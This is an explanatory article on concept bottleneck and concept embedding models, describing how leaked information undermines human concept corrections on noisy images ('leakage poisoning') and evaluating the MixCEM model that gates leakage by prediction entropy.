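# Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga on leakage poisoning and concept interventions under distribution shift

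## What are concept models, and why can corrections to them fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A concept model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first predicts properties that a person could check, such as whether the wings are black, then predicts the species from those properties. The properties are the concepts and the species is the label. If a birdwatcher spots a wrong concept, they can set it to its true value, and the network recomputes the species from the corrected concepts. Researchers call this an intervention, or a correction.

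Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that corrections to many recent concept models help much less than they should when the input differs from the training data, for instance when a photograph is noisy. They called the cause leakage poisoning. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga led that work at the University of Cambridge, where he had also been joint first author of the 2022 paper that introduced the concept embedding model, one of the affected designs. He is now a Junior Research Fellow at the University of Oxford, according to the tutorial slides for *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning* (Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026).

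### From photograph to species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) introduced the now standard form of concept models. A first network, the concept encoder, turns the image into numbers that represent the concepts. These numbers are the bottleneck, and a second network, the label predictor, computes the label from them alone. The simplest version, the vanilla concept bottleneck model (CBM), represents each concept with a single number, the estimated probability that the concept is present.

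Suppose the photograph shows a raven. The encoder outputs 0.98 for black plumage, 0.95 for a black bill and 0.2 for large size, and the label predictor outputs "crow". A birdwatcher who can judge the bird's size from the fence post beside it changes the 0.2 to 1. The encoder does not run again, but the label predictor uses the corrected score and now outputs "raven".

Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays and bird photographs, using the datasets' annotations in place of an expert's corrections. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis on a four-step scale, and correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts. For the birds, the researchers corrected related concepts as a group, because a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering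 separate questions about red, black and brown.

Corrections should help most on inputs that are hard for the network but easy for a person. A radiologist can often read a grainy scan unlike any in the training set, and could guide the network's prediction by supplying a few concepts. Inputs that differ from the training data through noise, blur or a new background are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution.

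### Why designers let information leak

A vanilla CBM is limited by its list of concepts. If nobody annotated scales, a network that must work from fur, stripes and number of legs will have trouble recognising reptiles. A concept set is complete when the image holds no further information about the label once the concepts are known.

The usual version of CUB is complete, partly because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that real datasets are typically incomplete, because annotation is expensive and it is hard to foresee which concepts a task will need. To imitate this, the 2025 study used CUB-Incomplete, which keeps a random 7 of the 28 concept groups (bill shape, head pattern, breast colour and so on), or 22 concepts in all. The vanilla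 CBM's accuracy dropped from 70.97% on the full set to 56.46% on CUB-Incomplete, while an ordinary network with no concepts scored about 71% on both.

The obvious remedy is to give the label predictor some other access to the image. Koh and colleagues already suggested a side channel for incomplete concept sets, but they noted that the channel might also carry information about a concept, in which case nobody could cleanly correct that concept alone. Later designs still included such access, in several forms.

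The Hybrid CBM, which goes back to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), adds numbers with no assigned meaning alongside the concepts in the bottleneck. The 2025 experiments on CUB-Incomplete used 50 of these alongside 22 concepts. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) instead starts from a trained network and fits an interpretable predictor to concept scores. The residual version of this model then freezes that predictor and fits a second one to the network's internal representation to make up for whatever the concepts lack.

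The concept embedding model (CEM) has no separate channel. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept's single number by a vector, and computed that vector from the image. For every concept $i$ the network produces two vectors, $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for the case that the concept is present and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for the case that it is absent, along with a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that it is present. What enters the bottleneck is the mixture

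$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}.$$

To correct a concept, a person sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0. If the network gave black wings a probability of 0.1 and the wings are black, the correction replaces the mostly "absent" mixture with $\hat{c}_i^{+}$. The training procedure makes such corrections at random, a quarter of the time, so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

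Two black-winged birds will usually have different "black wings" vectors, and the difference can contain a good deal of information. When the 2022 team examined the vectors for "has white wings", they found two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together, so a vector meant to represent wing colour also contained information about species.

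Leakage is information that reaches the label predictor through the concept representations or a side channel but isn't part of the concepts' meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) divides it into extra information about the task and extra information about other concepts. Leakage can occur even without vector representations. *Promises and Pitfalls* describes a network whose only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and whose task is to tell odd digits from even ones in a dataset with no 4s or 5s. The true concept values are always 0, so they don't help predict the label, but the predicted probabilities can, because small variations in them carry other information about the image.

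Leakage improves accuracy. On CUB-Incomplete, before any correction, the CEM reached 74.42%, the Hybrid CBM 72.13% and the residual post-hoc model 70.69%, all far above the vanilla CBM. Designers have continued to use leakage. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a residual pathway to another type of concept model, and the result is again far more accurate than the non-leaky alternatives on incomplete concept sets.

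### How the leak turns poisonous

Leaked information is only useful in a model that people correct if it survives the correction. If fixing the wing colour erased everything else in the wing-colour vector, the model would lose the facts that made up for its missing concepts. So a CEM computes both candidate vectors from the image, and a correction only chooses between them. In a Hybrid CBM, a correction leaves the extra numbers unchanged. In the 2022 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues counted this persistence as a merit. A CEM could withstand a few mistaken corrections, and they suggested that even the wrong vector still carried useful information about the label.

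The same persistence is harmful on an OOD image. The encoder computes the leaked values from an input unlike any in training, so they can fall far outside their usual range. Correcting the concepts does not change these values, and the label predictor still gives them the weight it learned from the training data.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. A network separates ravens from crows with one annotated concept, "large", and one leaked value. Ravens have wedge-shaped tails and crows have fan-shaped ones, but nobody annotated tail shape, so training has pushed the leaked value close to +1 for a wedge and −1 for a fan. The label predictor computes

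score = 2 × large + 1 × leaked value

and its answer is "raven" whenever the score is above zero. Take a clear photograph of a raven with its tail folded. The encoder misses the bird's size (large = 0) and mistakes the tail for a fan (leaked value = −1), so the score is −1 and the answer is "crow". A birdwatcher corrects the size, the score rises to 2 − 1 = +1, and the answer becomes "raven". On in-distribution images this correction always works, because +1 is the lowest score a large bird can get.

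If the photograph is noisy, the encoder misses the size again, and the leaked value is −5, which never happened in training. The score is then −5. The correction adds 2, as before, but the leaked value outweighs it, so the score becomes 2 − 5 = −3 and the answer is still "crow".

A vanilla CBM for the same task might use the score 2 × large − 1. Once the birdwatcher sets "large" to 1, the score is +1 for any photograph, because the image could affect the score only through the value that the correction replaced with a constant. A real CEM is more complicated than the invented network, since its 22 concepts take up 352 numbers in the bottleneck and each number mixes concept and leak. But correcting every concept has the same result, and the whole bottleneck still depends on the image.

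### The effect on the incomplete bird task

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured this by speckling each test image, setting up to 10% of its colour values to their minimum or maximum. They then corrected concept groups in random order until all had been corrected. The accuracies on CUB-Incomplete, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
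|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla CBM | 56.46 | 79.58 | 5.42 | 79.58 |
| CEM | 74.42 | 92.08 | 6.84 | 44.61 |
| Hybrid CBM | 72.13 | 87.54 | 4.81 | 24.33 |
| Residual post-hoc CBM | 70.69 | 77.18 | 4.82 | 18.37 |

The vanilla CBM's two figures have to be equal, because once all 22 numbers are constants, the label predictor receives the same input for the clean and noisy versions of a photograph. The figures are still useful as a baseline. With everything corrected, the CEM is 12.5 percentage points better than the vanilla CBM on clean images and 35 points worse on noisy ones.

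Corrections raised the CEM's accuracy on noisy images from 6.84% to 44.61%. This is a larger gain in percentage points than on clean images, where the model had much less room to improve. But even when a person supplies all 22 true concepts, the model identifies the right species in less than half of the noisy images, compared with 92% of the clean ones.

Noise hiding the details that the CEM needs on top of its concepts would explain some of the gap, but not most of it. The researchers also trained a small network on the concept labels alone, and with all 22 concepts it reached 87.56% accuracy. If the leaked information had merely gone missing, a model able to rely on its concepts would have scored close to that. The CEM scored about half as much, so the leaked values must have been pushing the label predictor towards wrong species. In a two-dimensional projection of the bottleneck, clean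 and noisy images form separate clouds even after someone has corrected every concept, which fits this explanation. Such projections distort distances, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

Some concept models lose accuracy as people correct them for reasons other than leakage poisoning. One variant of the vanilla CBM represents each concept as an unbounded score (a logit) instead of a probability, and these scores leak information. On incomplete tasks, its accuracy fell as people made more corrections, probably because each correction overwrites a score and removes the useful information leaked through it. This is the reverse of the CEM's problem.

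### Two properties that pull against each other

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded from these results that a concept model for real use should meet two requirements. They called the first completeness-agnosticism, meaning that a model's label accuracy does not depend on how complete its training concepts are. For example, training on 22 bird concepts should give roughly the same accuracy as training on a complete set. The vanilla CBM clearly fails this requirement, and the CEM comes close to meeting it.

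The second is bounded intervenability, a floor under the accuracy that corrections must deliver. After a person has corrected some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that works from those concepts alone and never receives the image. Write $S$ for the set of corrected concepts and $c_S$ for their true values. The condition is that for every such set, and for any test distribution $\mathcal{P}_{\text{te}}$,

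$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)\sim\mathcal{P}_{\text{te}}}\big[\mathcal{I}(x,S,c_S)_y\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)\sim\mathcal{P}_{\text{d}}}\big[\mathbb{P}(y\mid c_S)\big].$$

The left side is the probability $\mathcal{I}(x,S,c_S)_y$ that the corrected model assigns to the true label $y$ of the image $x$, averaged over the test data, which may be noisy or otherwise shifted. The right side is the average probability of the true label given only the corrected concepts, under the real data distribution $\mathcal{P}_{\text{d}}$. This is a modest requirement. If a person has told the model six things about a bird, the model should do at least as well as a competent guesser who was told the same six things but had no image.

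Nobody can compute the right-hand side exactly for a real dataset, so the small network trained on concept labels is used to estimate it. On CUB-Incomplete, the estimated floor is 55.53% with 60% of the groups corrected and 87.56% with all of them corrected. On noisy images, the CEM scored 29.71% and 44.61%. The vanilla CBM also fell below the floor, but by much less, scoring 49.52% and 79.58%. A model can therefore be free of leakage poisoning and still lack bounded intervenability. Koh and colleagues noticed a likely reason in 2020. When the two halves of a CBM train together, the label predictor learns from predicted concepts, so true concept values are slightly unfamiliar to it.

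The two demands place conflicting requirements on the bottleneck after a correction. Completeness-agnosticism requires information outside the annotated concepts to keep passing from the image to the label after someone corrects those concepts. Bounded intervenability requires the corrected bottleneck to resemble those the label predictor was trained on, even when the image is unfamiliar. Keeping the path for extra information always open meets the first requirement but not the second, and closing it permanently does the reverse. This argument is based on how existing models behave and is not a proof. It applies to models whose leak has a fixed strength, so a model that leaks on familiar images and stops on unfamiliar ones might meet both requirements.

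Such a model needs a safe fallback and a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The 2025 study took both from the behaviour of existing models. The vanilla CBM showed that constants are a safe fallback. Its accuracy curves for clean and noisy images converged as corrections accumulated and met once every concept had been corrected. This happened because each correction replaced part of the bottleneck with a constant that the label predictor had been trained on, so correcting half of the concepts brought half of the bottleneck back in-distribution.

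The CEM's concept predictions were markedly less certain on noisy bird photographs than on clean ones. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no concept is 0 when the predicted probability is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at a probability of 0.5. A concept with probability 0.99 has an entropy of about 0.08, and one with probability 0.6 has an entropy of about 0.97. Their new model, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), gives each concept a constant vector plus an image-dependent addition, and shrinks the addition as the entropy rises.

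## How does MixCEM decide how much leaked information to use?

During training, MixCEM learns two constant vectors for each concept, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call these vectors global embeddings. The pair for "black wings" represents what black or non-black wings generally imply about a bird's species. A second set of vectors adds information specific to each photograph.

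### From image to label

A standard image-recognition network, ResNet-18 in the bird experiments, first turns the photograph $x$ into a list of features $\psi(x)$. For each concept $i$, two linear functions of those features give the residual embeddings, one for "present" and one for "absent":

$$r_i^{\pm}(x) = R_i^{\pm}\,\psi(x) + b_i^{\pm}.$$

Information can leak through the residuals. The matrices $R_i^{\pm}$ and offsets $b_i^{\pm}$ are learned, and nothing restricts the residual for "black wings" to information about wings.

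To predict the concept, MixCEM adds each residual at full strength to the matching global embedding $\bar{c}_i^{\pm}$, joins the two sums end to end, and converts a weighted total into a probability:

$$\hat{p}_i = \sigma\big(v \cdot [\,\bar{c}_i^{+} + r_i^{+}(x),\; \bar{c}_i^{-} + r_i^{-}(x)\,]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and all concepts share the weights $v$. The model then calculates how uncertain that probability is, using the entropy in bits,

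$$H(\hat{p}) = -\hat{p}\log_2 \hat{p} - (1-\hat{p})\log_2(1-\hat{p}),$$

and builds the vectors it will use for the label:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

These are the contextual embeddings. The factor $1 - H(\hat{p}_i)$ controls how much leaked information they include, letting the whole residual through when the model is certain about the concept and none of it at a probability of 0.5. Like a CEM, MixCEM mixes the two embeddings into one vector $\hat{c}_i$, using $\hat{p}_i$ as the weight. A linear layer then predicts the label from the vectors for all the concepts.

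Embeddings in the bird task have 16 numbers each, but this example uses two. Suppose the global embedding for "black wings present" is (1, 0) and a photograph produces the residual (0.4, −0.6).

| Predicted probability | Gate | "Present" embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.86 | (1.34, −0.52) |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | (1.21, −0.32) |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | (1.11, −0.17) |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | (1.01, −0.02) |

The gate gives the same value whether the model is confident that a concept is present or absent, so probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 both give 0.86. The value falls steeply at first as confidence drops, and a model that is 90% sure of a concept already loses almost half of the residual.

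MixCEM scales the leak gradually for each concept, rather than turning it on or off for a whole image. If the wings are blurred and the bill is sharp, the bill's residual can still pass almost intact. Because the scaling is gradual, a large enough residual can still affect the embedding when the gate is nearly closed. If noise made the residual ten times larger, (4, −6), a probability of 0.6 would still keep the embedding close to the constant (1, 0), at (1.12, −0.17). At 0.8, the embedding would be (2.11, −1.67), further from the constant than the ordinary residual could move it with the gate fully open.

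### What a correction changes

When a person corrects a concept, the true value replaces $\hat{p}_i$ in the mixing step. By then the model has already used its own uncertainty to compute the contextual embeddings. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' equations, the corrected concept's vector therefore becomes exactly $c_i^{+}$ or $c_i^{-}$, and its residual is still scaled by the original prediction.

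Suppose the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.4 on a noisy photograph, and a birdwatcher can see that the wings are black. The gate is 0.03, so the corrected vector is (1.01, −0.02), which is almost the same as the constant. On a clear photograph, the model might be confidently wrong and give a probability of 0.02. The corrected vector is then (1.34, −0.52), which keeps most of the extra information about the bird.

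The design would fail if the gate also used the corrected value. A probability of exactly 1 or 0 has zero entropy, so every correction would fully open its gate, even on noisy images. A fully corrected MixCEM would then be vulnerable to leakage poisoning, much like a CEM.

Correcting a concept also leaves the residual unchanged. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* instead models concepts and leaked variables jointly, so that correcting a concept shifts the leaked values correlated with it.

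### Training the fallback

A closed gate is only useful if the label predictor can work from the global embeddings. Ordinary training gives no guarantee of this, since the model could put most of the useful information in the residuals and leave the constants nearly empty. The training loss therefore has three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(\hat{c})\big) + \lambda_c\,\text{BCE}(c, \hat{p}) + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(\bar{c})\big)\Big].$$

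The first term penalises wrong label predictions, and the second, a binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong concept probabilities. $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_p$ weight the second and third terms relative to the first.

The third term again penalises wrong labels, but the label predictor $f$ uses a different bottleneck, $\bar{c}$. For each concept, $\bar{c}$ contains the global "present" embedding if the concept is truly present and the global "absent" embedding if it is not. The photograph does not affect $\bar{c}$. Correcting every concept while every gate is closed would produce the same bottleneck, so the label predictor trains on the kind of input it will receive after a person corrects the concepts for a badly degraded image.

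Because $f$ is linear, the fallback amounts to a linear classifier on the true concepts. It can add up the evidence from a black bill and a wedge-shaped tail, but it can't give the combination any weight beyond the sum of their separate contributions.

The researchers also derive the loss from a probabilistic model of how concepts, residuals and labels relate. They introduce the third term through an approximation, to make the global embeddings as informative as possible on their own. The derivation is better read as motivating the term than as proving that it belongs there. Espinosa Zarlenga later generalised the idea into a loss for other concept models. This loss penalises wrong label predictions made after all concepts are set to their true values.

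Training uses random corrections at the same rate as in the CEM and adds dropout, which sets residuals to zero at random so that the model learns to work when any subset of them is missing. The best dropout probability ranged from 0.1 on CUB-Incomplete to 0.9 on CelebA, a face-recognition task with six concepts.

MixCEM keeps using dropout after training. For each image, it draws 50 versions of the bottleneck with different residuals missing and averages the label predictions. Its predictions are therefore slightly random, and the paper gives its uncorrected accuracy on CUB-Incomplete as 74.54% in one table and 74.56% in another.

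The final step adjusts the concept probabilities. Neural networks are often overconfident, so predictions made with 98% confidence are right less than 98% of the time. An overconfident MixCEM would set its gates too high. Platt scaling corrects this by converting each probability back to its unbounded score $z_i$ and fitting two numbers per concept, $a_i$ and $b_i$, so that $\sigma(a_i z_i + b_i)$ matches the true concepts better. The researchers freeze the rest of the model and fit these numbers on validation images (1,198 for the bird task). If the fit gave $a_i = 0.5$ and $b_i = 0$, a probability of 0.98 would become 0.875, and the gate would drop from 0.86 to 0.46.

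### Which parts matter, and what they cost

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied these ingredients one at a time. To save computation, they ran most of the tests on CUB-Incomplete with a quarter of the training images, about 1,200 photographs for 200 species. The results therefore indicate the direction of each effect more reliably than its size.

The most harmful setting was a small weight on the third term, which made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Results were stable at weights of about 1 or more. Random corrections during training generally helped on clean images, but much less than they did for the CEM, probably because the third term already trains the label predictor to use true concepts.

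Dropout made little difference on CUB-Incomplete unless the researchers dropped every residual, which cut off the leak and lowered the model's uncorrected accuracy. On CelebA, any amount of dropout clearly improved corrections on noisy images. Platt scaling helped most on noisy images in CUB-Incomplete and AwA2-Incomplete, where the model has to identify one of 50 animal species from nine concepts. It made results worse on CelebA, whose concepts are subjective enough that the model may not have been overconfident before scaling.

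Most surprisingly, corrections still raised label accuracy substantially with $\lambda_c$ set to zero, on both noisy and clean images. In this setting, nothing trains the concept probabilities directly, and the model's concept predictions got worse. A model can evidently benefit from being given the true concepts even if it predicts them poorly.

That result also raises a doubt about the gate. The entropy of $\hat{p}_i$ need not measure uncertainty about a concept that $\hat{p}_i$ was never trained to predict, but corrections to noisy images kept working. This suggests that the third term produces much of the effect usually credited to the gate. No ablation settles the question by removing only the gate. The Platt scaling experiment comes closest. Once a person has corrected every concept, the predicted probabilities can affect the label only through the gate, so any remaining benefit from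 Platt scaling must come from better gating. But MixCEM also reached high accuracy after corrections without Platt scaling.

The extra computation is modest. On the full bird task, MixCEM took 1.497 milliseconds per image, about 4.2% more than the CEM's 1.437. The 50 bottlenecks add little time, presumably because the image network, which requires much more computation, needs to run only once. Training on that task took 50 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for the CEM. The two trained equally fast on CUB-Incomplete, and the researchers warn that shared machines made these timings noisy. The global embeddings add only 704 parameters on CUB-Incomplete, compared with roughly 11 million in ResNet-18.

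The extra tuning is more noticeable, since MixCEM adds the third term's weight, the dropout probability and the choice of whether to calibrate. People who can't run a search over these settings can start from the example in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' released code, which uses a weight of 1, a dropout probability of 0.5 and 30 rounds of calibration.

### When uncertainty is a poor sign of shift

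The gate depends on the model's confidence in its prediction of a concept, which is only a proxy for whether the image is unfamiliar. The equations imply that this proxy can fail in two ways.

A familiar image can contain an ambiguous concept. If a leaf covers the bill in a photograph, the probability for "hooked bill" may be near 0.5, and the gate then removes that concept's residual even though nothing is wrong with the residual. Correcting the concept doesn't restore it. The damage is limited because other concepts can still leak similar information and the constant remains available.

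The opposite failure is more serious. If the model is 98% sure of a concept on an unfamiliar image, 86% of the residual gets through, however distorted, and correcting the concept doesn't change that share. This can happen because MixCEM computes the concept probability from the full-strength residuals that the gate is meant to control. A shift that makes them abnormally large can also push the score far from zero, so the model could be most confident when the leak is most distorted.

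However, concept predictions did become less certain on noisy bird images. This directly supports the premise, but the evidence comes from a CEM, one dataset and one kind of noise. Research on ordinary image classifiers is less encouraging. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six types of network on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The older types, including the ResNet family that MixCEM uses, were overconfident and became extremely so as the shift grew. Newer networks tended to be underconfident on familiar images and were better calibrated on shifted ones. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes such overconfidence to networks using fine visual detail as a shortcut, because shifts tend to alter that detail.

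These results are compatible with the bird finding. Overconfidence means that confidence exceeds accuracy, so if a network's accuracy falls faster than its confidence on noisy images, it can become both less confident and more overconfident. The gate depends only on confidence, so it will still close somewhat in such a case, but less than the model's error rate would justify. The classifiers also predicted one label out of many, whereas MixCEM's gate uses separate yes-or-no predictions, which may behave differently.

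Platt scaling can't be relied on to close the gap, because MixCEM fits it on images that resemble the training data. It also maps equal probabilities for a concept to equal new ones, so a noisy photograph and a clear one that both start at 0.98 end up with equally open gates. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives a similar reason for the failure of temperature scaling, a simpler relative of Platt scaling, on degraded images: rescaling confidence can't add a distinction that the original scores lack. Hekler and colleagues found that calibration after training helped less as the shift grew, and in extreme cases made matters worse.

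MixCEM's gates might close more dependably if the calibration step included some unfamiliar images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different geographic region. For single models, the most reliable methods also used a small set of pictures unrelated to the task. These were photographs of textures, and they made up about a tenth of the calibration data. However, adding them often made calibration worse on familiar images, which in MixCEM could mean discarding useful leaked information from clear photographs.

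## How strong is the evidence that MixCEM makes corrections work under shift?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested MixCEM by degrading test images, correcting the concepts and measuring how often the model then predicted the right label. Most of their evidence comes from four image collections and one kind of noise, with smaller experiments on other shifts.

### How the experiments worked

Besides CUB and CUB-Incomplete, the researchers used AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with 85 yes-or-no concepts. AwA2-Incomplete keeps nine of these concepts, chosen at random: black, grey, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

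In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is a combination of eight facial attributes, which allows 256 possible answers. Six of the attributes serve as concepts, so the model has to get the other two from the image. CIFAR-10 has small pictures of ten kinds of object. The researchers labelled its 143 concepts using CLIP, a model that compares images with text, instead of human annotators. CLIP scored how well each concept's description fitted each picture, and the researchers counted the concept as present if the score was in the top half.

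They compared MixCEM with the vanilla, hybrid and post-hoc CBMs, the CEM, and two models from 2023, IntCEM and ProbCBM. IntCEM is a CEM that receives corrections during training and learns which concepts are most worth correcting. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. Correcting a concept in a ProbCBM replaces its vector with a constant, so once every concept is corrected, the model's prediction no longer depends on the image, as with a vanilla CBM.

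The team trained each model three times from different random starting points and chose each model's settings by the area under its intervention curve on validation images. An intervention curve plots label accuracy against the share of concepts corrected, and the area under it is roughly the average accuracy as that share increases. The main tests used the same salt-and-pepper noise and the same random order of corrections as the CUB-Incomplete results for the CEM.

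The researchers again used the small concept-only network to set the floor for bounded intervenability. During training, they hid each concept value from it a quarter of the time so that it could predict from any subset of concepts.

### Noisy images and missing concepts

MixCEM did best on the two incomplete tasks it was mainly designed for. The table gives percentage accuracy on noisy images after corrections to 20%, 60% and all of the concept groups.

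| Model | Birds, 20% | Birds, 60% | Birds, all | Animals, 20% | Animals, 60% | Animals, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixCEM | 27.73 | 68.61 | 90.42 | 33.74 | 58.95 | 83.74 |
| IntCEM | 20.12 | 54.21 | 78.03 | 26.32 | 33.38 | 42.13 |
| ProbCBM | 13.06 | 55.05 | 87.80 | 18.82 | 43.85 | 75.58 |
| Residual post-hoc CBM | 7.09 | 12.28 | 18.37 | 33.31 | 52.96 | 76.00 |
| Concept-only estimate | 7.82 | 55.53 | 87.56 | 14.17 | 47.82 | 76.35 |

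MixCEM stayed above the estimated floor throughout both curves. When every concept was corrected, the CEM, the model most similar to MixCEM, reached 35.45% on the animals, 48 points below MixCEM.

The animal result also shows that MixCEM can get useful information from noisy images. Every animal of a species has the same nine concept values in this dataset, and some species share all nine, so a classifier that uses only the concepts cannot tell those species apart. The concept-only network and the fully corrected ProbCBM both scored about 76%, so MixCEM's extra 7 or 8 points must come from the images. On the birds, its advantage over the fully corrected ProbCBM was only 2.6 points, and its accuracy varied by about 1.2 points between training runs.

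The case for MixCEM rests on its combination of high accuracy on clean images and good recovery on noisy ones. No other model in the study achieved this on both incomplete tasks. ProbCBM recovers from noise completely once someone has corrected every concept, but it is much less accurate on clean images. Before any correction, it identified 60.56% of clean CUB-Incomplete birds, compared with 74.56% for MixCEM, and the gap on the animals was over 21 points.

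ProbCBM also shows that the amount of leakage matters less than what happens to it after a correction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four concept models, with one training run each, and found the most in ProbCBM, slightly more than in the CEM. But correcting a concept in ProbCBM discards whatever leaked through that concept's vector, so leakage can't distort a prediction made after every concept has been corrected.

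Noise ruined the residual post-hoc CBM's corrections on the bird dataset but did little harm on the animal dataset, where the model nearly matched MixCEM after the first few corrections. Leakage evidently doesn't always cause severe poisoning, and the study doesn't explain why the results differ so much between the two datasets.

### When the concepts are complete

The full AwA2 task gives the clearest demonstration of leakage poisoning. Its 85 concepts determine the species, and the concept-only network got every answer right when it had all of them. On noisy images, the CEM had the same 85 true values but identified only 44.81% of the animals, so missing information can't explain the failure. IntCEM identified 64.68%, and MixCEM identified all of them.

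But the vanilla CBM, which has no deliberate leak, scored 99.49%. A simple model can do well when a person corrects every concept in a complete set. MixCEM's advantage over the vanilla CBM appeared with fewer corrections. With only 20% of the groups corrected, MixCEM scored 45.51% on the noisy animals and the vanilla CBM scored 33.86%. The ordinary post-hoc CBM, which has no residual pathway, scored slightly higher than both, at 47.41%.

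Leakage poisoning was mild on the full bird task. Even the CEM's accuracy recovered to 96.14% on noisy images, and IntCEM's stayed within one percentage point of MixCEM's once 40% of the concept groups were set to their true values.

MixCEM's robustness came with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Before corrections, its accuracy was within 1.5 points of the CEM's on all six tasks, and slightly higher on CUB-Incomplete and CelebA. It was usually a little worse at predicting concepts. After full correction on clean CUB-Incomplete images, it reached 96.64%, just above IntCEM's 96.08%.

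### Where MixCEM misses the floor

The results for CIFAR-10 and CelebA are much less favourable. These are again accuracies on noisy images, in per cent.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-10, all | CelebA, 20% | CelebA, 60% | CelebA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixCEM | 48.75 | 77.48 | 88.85 | 18.11 | 30.95 | 62.53 |
| Vanilla CBM | 51.25 | 81.61 | 89.31 | 14.37 | 24.83 | 40.18 |
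| ProbCBM | 37.02 | 69.50 | 90.87 | 19.48 | 31.11 | 62.96 |
| IntCEM | 48.52 | 73.12 | 82.91 | 14.33 | 20.81 | 33.16 |
| Concept-only estimate | 63.88 | 86.33 | 91.32 | 13.04 | 39.43 | 54.79 |

On CIFAR-10, MixCEM was below the estimated floor in every tabulated result after corrections began, by as much as 15 points. The vanilla CBM beat it in every tabulated result, including the one at the start. On CelebA, MixCEM was below the floor with 40%, 60% and 80% of the concepts corrected, which the researchers call a "short instance". ProbCBM performed about as well as MixCEM throughout.

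Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute both shortfalls to noisy concept labels. CLIP's scores can be wrong, and people disagree about some of the facial attributes in CelebA. That is plausible, but the shortfalls could also arise because concept values in CIFAR-10 and CelebA vary between images of the same class, as they would in most real uses. In the bird and animal datasets, CUB and AwA2, every image of a species has the same values. Only two of the datasets have varying values, and both also have noisy labels, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

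The researchers also state that MixCEM has a larger area under its intervention curve than its competitors on every task, for both clean and noisy images, but their table shows exceptions. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the vanilla CBM's area is 71.31 and MixCEM's is 68.46. ProbCBM is slightly ahead on noisy CelebA images, and IntCEM is slightly ahead on clean images in CUB, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Most of these gaps are small, but the table supports only the narrower claim that MixCEM usually has the largest area, with a clear lead on noisy images when hand-annotated concepts are incomplete and fixed for each species.

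On CelebA, the estimated floor is too low. A fully corrected ProbCBM uses only the true concepts and scored 62.96%, so the best concept-only classifier must do at least that well, which is about 8 points above the small network's 54.79%. MixCEM's 62.53% also exceeded the network's score, and the researchers took this as a sign that MixCEM was using helpful leakage from noisy images. But ProbCBM did just as well without leakage, so MixCEM's score is not evidence of helpful leakage.

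The estimate may also be too low near the start of the curves. The network trained with about a quarter of its concepts hidden. When a person has corrected only 20% of the concepts, the other 80% are hidden, and training almost never included such cases. A better-trained network might set a higher baseline for MixCEM to beat after a few corrections.

### Other kinds of shift

Salt-and-pepper noise is only one of many ways a real camera or scanner can fail. The researchers therefore repeated the test on CUB-Incomplete and both AwA2 tasks with images that were blurred, shrunk, or randomly rotated and rescaled. MixCEM again responded better to corrections than the other models. When images were shrunk to 25% of their original size and every concept was corrected, it was up to about 20 points more accurate than the CEM and IntCEM.

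In another experiment, each input contained 11 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the model had to decide whether their sum exceeded a quarter of the maximum possible sum. The concepts identified only five of the digits. At test time, the researchers replaced the handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

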